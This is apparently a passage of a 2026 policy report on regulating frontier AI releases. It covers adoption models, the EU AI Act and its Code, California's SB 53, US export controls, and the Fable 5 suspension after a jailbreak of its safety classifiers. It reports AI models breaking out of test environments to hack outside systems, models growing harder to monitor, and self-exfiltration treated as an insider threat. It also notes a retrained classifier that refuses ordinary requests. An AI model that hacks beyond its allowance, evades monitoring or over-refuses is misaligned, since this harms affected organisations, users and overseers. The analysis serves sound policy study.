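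Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI in the real world, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, a delay postpones both the benefits and the information that would justify caution, so faster adoption is generally better. The argument is stronger if people can reverse adoption when they find a problem. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

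The disagreement is mainly about where information comes from, which differs from one harm to another. Schools could not have learned from a laboratory test how students would use chatbots for homework. By contrast, AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability on a simulated network, without exposing any real company. Gans's argument works for the first kind of harm, provided that somebody collects the evidence and can act on it. It works badly for a pandemic, where the first real case could be the catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument also has a practical weakness, because regulators learn little from a month's delay unless someone runs tests during it. A delay is easiest to justify when there is a particular test to run and its result could change the decision.

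### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a limited trial as a way to learn from an AI's use while remaining cautious. In the first of two periods, a developer can release its AI to everyone or only to a small group. The results may reveal how harmful the AI is, and in the second period the developer can release it widely or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes.

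A developer that ignores the harm to others will release too much, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has a million people and each user of an AI product gains $100 from it. Each user also imposes an expected cost of 0.02 cents on every person, for instance by making fraud slightly more common. Nobody would notice so small a cost, but across a million people it comes to $200 per user. Society would be better off without the product, yet the developer will sell it anyway. If a trial then showed that the true cost was 0.005 cents per person, or $50 per user, a full release would be worthwhile.

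In the model, each additional tester raises the chance of learning something useful, but by less than the one before. With m testers, that chance is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of testers that guarantees an answer and a is less than 1. For example, if k is 10,000 and a is 0.5, 2,500 testers give a 50% chance. The regulator should keep adding testers until the expected harm from one more outweighs the value of what that tester might reveal. If the expected harm is low enough at the start, the regulator should skip the trial and allow full release.

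Liability seems simpler, and in this model it works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks. But for the product with an expected cost of $200 per user, a developer that thinks the harm is only a quarter as likely expects to pay $50, so it releases the product and earns what it believes is a profit. Bankruptcy weakens the incentive to be careful further, because it cancels any damages the company can't pay.

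A tax before release could correct for a developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. Optimistic developers would owe more, so they would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy is to limit the number of users during a trial and then either approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. Under this policy, the regulator controls the number of users directly, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

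The policy looks perfect partly because the economists judge it by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will block products that would have done more good than harm. In the model, running a trial has no fixed cost and everyone sees the results, whereas a real developer may know more about its trial than the regulator does. The economists also warn that large companies could gain influence over the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

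In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that compulsory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if the tests were cheap. The 2026 version puts much more weight on disagreement about risk, which makes liability less effective. Because the results changed with the model, governments should be wary of treating either version as proof that one legal tool is best. Liability remains useful where developers know the risks well and courts can trace the damage, but it may also discourage innovation. An earlier draft by Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

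A trial is valuable only if its result can still change what happens. If a release cannot be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Open-weight releases are almost impossible to reverse, so nearly all the evidence has to come from closed tests before release. A model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers is much better suited to a trial, and a government can reasonably approve it on weaker evidence if it has the power to withdraw the model later.

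## What must frontier developers already do by law?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The rules in force in 2026 mostly require them to examine their own models, record what they find and report it to a regulator or the public. The EU's regulator can also restrict or withdraw a model, though it has not yet done so. China comes closest to requiring approval before release, but its checks largely concern political content.

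### The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning roughly that they are capable enough to do large-scale damage. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the duties bind any company offering such a model in the EU unless it gets a waiver from the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

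Article 55 of the Act sets out developers' main duties, which are to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models."

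Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, while Meta declined and must show another way that it complies with the Act. In its guidance, the Commission warns companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, so signing makes dealings with the regulator more predictable.

After signing the Code, a company writes a framework that explains how it will measure risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It then examines each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. Where the assessment calls for it, evaluators should be able to read the model's written reasoning and test a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Outside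 evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The company must also decide which thieves it is defending against. Kodama and Chen report that the list must at least include outside criminals and insiders. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.

Before placing the model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the report covers the systemic risks the company identified, how it analyzed them and what it did to reduce them. Under the Code, the company also explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system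 is safe enough for a stated use. However, the company chooses its own standard of acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the office to agree. If the office finds the report alarming, it has to open a separate procedure.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

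*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint others to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Companies can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, and fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. This gives the company a fair chance to fix a problem, but it suits slow-moving dangers better than sudden ones.

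Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no request at that stage because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

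*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early December, it had announced no fine or order against a frontier model.

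The break-ins are a difficult first case because they happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

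The exemption is easiest to defend for an unreleased prototype. It is harder to defend for a company testing a model already on sale, because that model is no longer in the stage the definition describes. If the lawyers are right that the exemption covers even those models, the EU's duties would not apply at the stage where the known break-ins occurred.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 succeeds the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have more duties.

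A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its models from theft. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. Few other rules cover a developer's internal use of its models, but this statute requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

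SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing service that would give more researchers access to the hardware they need for AI work.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It doesn't require a safety case, which is an argument that a particular model is safe enough, though some summaries say it does. A company could publish worrying test results and release the model the same day, provided its framework allowed that. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that SB 53 also lacks the compulsory outside audits and "kill switch" of earlier proposals.

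The law's main force comes from fining large developers that break their own frameworks. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. But this also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a company that commits to halt a release when a test score passes a certain level takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "consider appropriate steps." A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

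California's fines are also small next to the EU's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen note that it still requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee it, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

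Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois lawmakers have taken up their own frontier AI measure, SB 315. The dispute over who should decide on a release includes whether Congress should replace such state laws with a single national rule.

### The federal government's voluntary review

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, offers developers a voluntary government review that covers only cyber risks. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have crossed it.

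The order also told the agencies to design a framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. If a company gave the government access for the full 30 days and then gave its partners access for three weeks, the public release would come 51 days after the government's access began.

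The wait is meant to give defenders a head start. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A month's delay is easier to justify because defenders can use it to fix systems that attackers could otherwise break into with a model's help. October's PHP emergency showed how valuable that time can be.

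Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered compulsory reviews and dropped the idea.

The agencies had until August 1 to produce the framework. Three days later, the White House went over a draft with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, SiliconANGLE reported. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. The public therefore can't tell what the government tests for or what it asks of a developer whose model does well at hacking.

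The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. It says he decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. But a developer that declined a review would break no rule in Trump's order. A company that sells to the government, or fears its other powers, may still not feel free to decline. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request, but it could have done so voluntarily or under pressure. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because although some of the tests must stay secret so that people can't use them to learn how to attack computer systems, the government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for requesting a delay and the number of requests it makes.

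### The four layers of the White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 29, 2026, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers more kinds of risk than the executive order. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

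1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
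4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In Anthropic's break-ins, for example, the first layer would have included isolating the test environment. A second-layer team that tried to reach the internet from inside that environment might have found the open connection before a model did. An outside auditor could then have asked why nobody had checked earlier, and the directors could have demanded a fix.

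The EU's Code has a similar structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, providing assurance, and overseeing the whole. A company that follows the Code would already have most of what the accord calls for. But the Commission can enforce the Act's duties, whereas Trump described the accord as "morally binding."

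The accord does not prevent a company from releasing a product after an auditor finds a failure. The company's directors decide what to do, and they answer to shareholders who may want the product on sale. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, asks who will check the auditors and calls this a giant loophole (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair, because a company could pick a lenient auditor if the choice is its own.

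The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

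California could enforce part of the accord without a new law. If a large developer commits to outside audits in its frontier AI framework, the state can fine it for skipping one.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies whose systems took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, and which meet further criteria in the government's decree, must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A fine that small would hardly deter a frontier developer, so the law depends on the ministry's orders and on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

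China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators register a service before it opens to the public, so they can hold back its release. The measures ban content such as incitement to overthrow the state, fraud and discrimination, but a registered chatbot has not necessarily passed a test for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they largely do not cover internal deployment.

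| Rules | Who is covered | Main step before release | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess risks and report to the AI Office | Yes, by a separate order |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a transparency report | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Publish a more detailed framework | No |
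| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Offer the government up to 30 days' access (optional) | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Set up controls and audits (voluntary) | No |
| South Korea's Framework Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks | It can order a company to stop a violation |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services that could shape opinion | Complete a security assessment and filing | Yes, in practice |

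### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure is cheap by the break-even test because a company can prepare its reports while it tests the model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. If disclosure prevented 1% of that damage, it would save $5 million on average, enough to pay for a sizable compliance team.

It can prevent even 1% only if somebody uses the information. Customers can choose a safer product, investors can ask questions, and legislators can write better rules. But the people most at risk may have no such influence. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it did not matter whether Hugging Face was a customer, and reading a safety framework would not have kept the models out.

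The events of 2026 are discouraging evidence of how well these laws work. When OpenAI disclosed the first break-in, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, and the EU had expected signatories to follow the Code for almost a year. According to Basu, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some people inside the company evidently knew of the risks, but publishing a framework doesn't oblige executives to heed a warning. Still, nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without these laws, which also gave the European Commission the right to demand answers when the companies' voluntary documents fell short.

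Company reports can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything, as Anthropic's incomplete first search of its records showed. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups and their supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification would cost more than collecting reports, but it would make the reports much more useful.

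A published report lets outsiders compare companies and hold them to their promises, but full details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. A confidential report can include those details, though the public then has to trust the regulator to act on them. A sensible law would require a public summary and a full version for the authorities. SB 53 has stronger requirements for the public summary, while the EU's Code has stronger requirements for the confidential version. The framework under the executive order does not give the public either version.

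Even when a developer discloses everything fully and accurately, it still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical" rating, and no law in the United States or the EU required an outside authority to agree beforehand that the safeguards would hold. The launch may have been right if they do hold.

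## What happened when the US government took a released model offline?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new AI models. On June 12, his administration imposed a license requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

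### From release to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations for defensive security work, as it had done with a preview version in April.

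The US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the model for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

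Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to US officials on Friday, June 12. The administration had the National Security Agency review the findings and judged the evidence sufficient, Digital Today reported. In three calls with senior officials, Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was limited and not a serious threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

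At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only sure way to comply was to block everyone from both models. Its other models stayed available.

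### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its reasoning, so its case comes from what officials told reporters. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the workaround had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. They also complained that Anthropic had not taken their request for a fix seriously enough. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

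Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had found several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

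The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the argument about the Amazon report. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. The National Security Agency's review remains secret.

Officials may have had other worries. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying the administration suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. A third source told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute. Each concern calls for a different remedy, and Anthropic could not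 tell from the letter which one would bring its models back.

### Why the government used export law

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers, as Just Security explained in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world. It included those in the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country.

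It is unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model itself. The argument against the government in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on huge numbers of answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already applied. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company with developers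 in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped its case once access returned.

Export law was also a poor match for the problem because it controls who receives a technology, whereas the concern was what Fable 5 might do for anyone who got past its safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a hospital's security team in London lost it. Helen Toner, who directs a security research center at Georgetown University, objected in The Irish Times that the order cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for defense. AISI lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

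### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and two White House offices also took part in the technical talks, as Axios reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organizations regained access, Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Mythos, the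 version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions too, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, that view supports lifting the ban but weakens the case for having imposed it.

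Anthropic also made promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the three in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company offered the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

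With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would score very low on the first criterion. Neither officials nor the company had such a scale on June 12.

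The government has not explained in public why these changes satisfied it. Lutnick said in his letter that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to the three commitments, and in his post on X he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks," the risk that a technology ends up in the wrong hands. But Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. There was still no public explanation seven weeks later, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*.

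At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, came closest to explaining the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require a formal review. His answers did not explain why a department that had approved the model in early June judged it too dangerous a few days later.

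### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the request said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

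OpenAI began a preview on June 26 with about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The approval criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limit a short-term step toward a wide release and objected to making it the "long-term default," partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

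CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI scheduled the general launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. A source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

The official was right about the law, but declining a voluntary review carried a new risk after June 12. OpenAI had to answer the request while its main competitor's best models were offline under a government order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

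The request to OpenAI was still a much better way to regulate than the order to Anthropic. The request came before the release, so no customer lost a tool already in use, and the government ran tests during the delay.

### What the shutdown cost

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of customers' losses. Legion LegalTech told the court that its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential," but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew the suit before a judge could examine the claim. Other companies had to find out which of their products relied on the two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace connections hidden inside sales tools and automated workflows, and to check which foreign employees could reach the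 models through them.

The available figures are forecasts about Anthropic itself. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch kept its estimate of the company's annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

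The break-even test gives a rough comparison of the ban's cost and benefit. Customers still had Opus 4.8 and rival models, so they lost only the extra value of Fable 5. If that value was $2 billion a month, the invented figure used earlier, 19 days without it cost about $1.3 billion. A ban that prevented half of a $50 billion harm would be worth that cost if the chance of the harm was above 5%. But the ban would prevent very little if attackers could get the same help from other models. If it prevented only 1% of the damage, it would save $0.5 billion even if the harm was otherwise certain.

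The ban's value therefore depended mainly on whether Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. This could be tested, and Anthropic had made a first comparison with other models by the night of the order.

### A power to stop without a procedure

The best argument for the government's order is that on June 12 it could not be sure a narrow bypass would stay narrow. Centre Law Group, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, called a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, since officials can stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. The order worked within hours, unlike the 1937 recall of the poisoned medicine, and it was easy to reverse because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. It also led to a stronger safeguard, in the form of a new classifier, and to promises of government testing that no federal law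 required. The classifier adds little safety if the bypass exposed only routine abilities, but the testing could catch a more serious weakness in a later model.

The need to act quickly justifies a short suspension better than a long one. With the same invented figures, a three-day suspension costs $0.2 billion, so a 0.8% chance of harm would justify it if it could prevent half the damage. Three days might have been enough to compare Fable 5 with other models. But Lutnick's order ran "until further notice" and set no deadline for the government to produce its evidence or let the models return.

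The government also had no published standard for the recall. Anthropic warned that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could not release any new frontier models. Toner agreed that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argued that requiring perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful models. A workable standard would have to specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

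The lack of a standard made it hard to judge whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the order to that dispute. The administration denied any connection. Comparable OpenAI models stayed on sale, which the R Street Institute took as a sign that the order was not really about national security. With a published test, the government could have shown that Fable 5 failed it and the other models passed.

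A milder first step would have been for Anthropic to tighten its blocking of security-related requests and leave Fable 5 running for everything else, which is roughly how the model came back. Officials say they asked for a fix before sending the letter. But if Anthropic's side is right that the deadline was 90 minutes, that was too short to train and test a new classifier. When the calls failed, the government had no milder order available, because an export letter can only require a license.

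The letter explained how to apply for licenses to bring the models back, but it didn't say what Anthropic would have to prove. Individual licenses also make little sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The models returned through negotiation instead. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

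Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security." Under the June 30 letter, the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or it decides Anthropic has broken its promises.

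## How does approval before release work in other industries, and does it fit AI?

When the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no published standard for the decision and no list of what Anthropic had to prove. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants have both, along with decades of experience in refusing products. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as the power to require tests combined with the power to decide from the results whether a company may proceed. The two powers strengthen each other because companies take the tests seriously when they need approval, and the tests give the regulator evidence for a refusal.

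### Medicines

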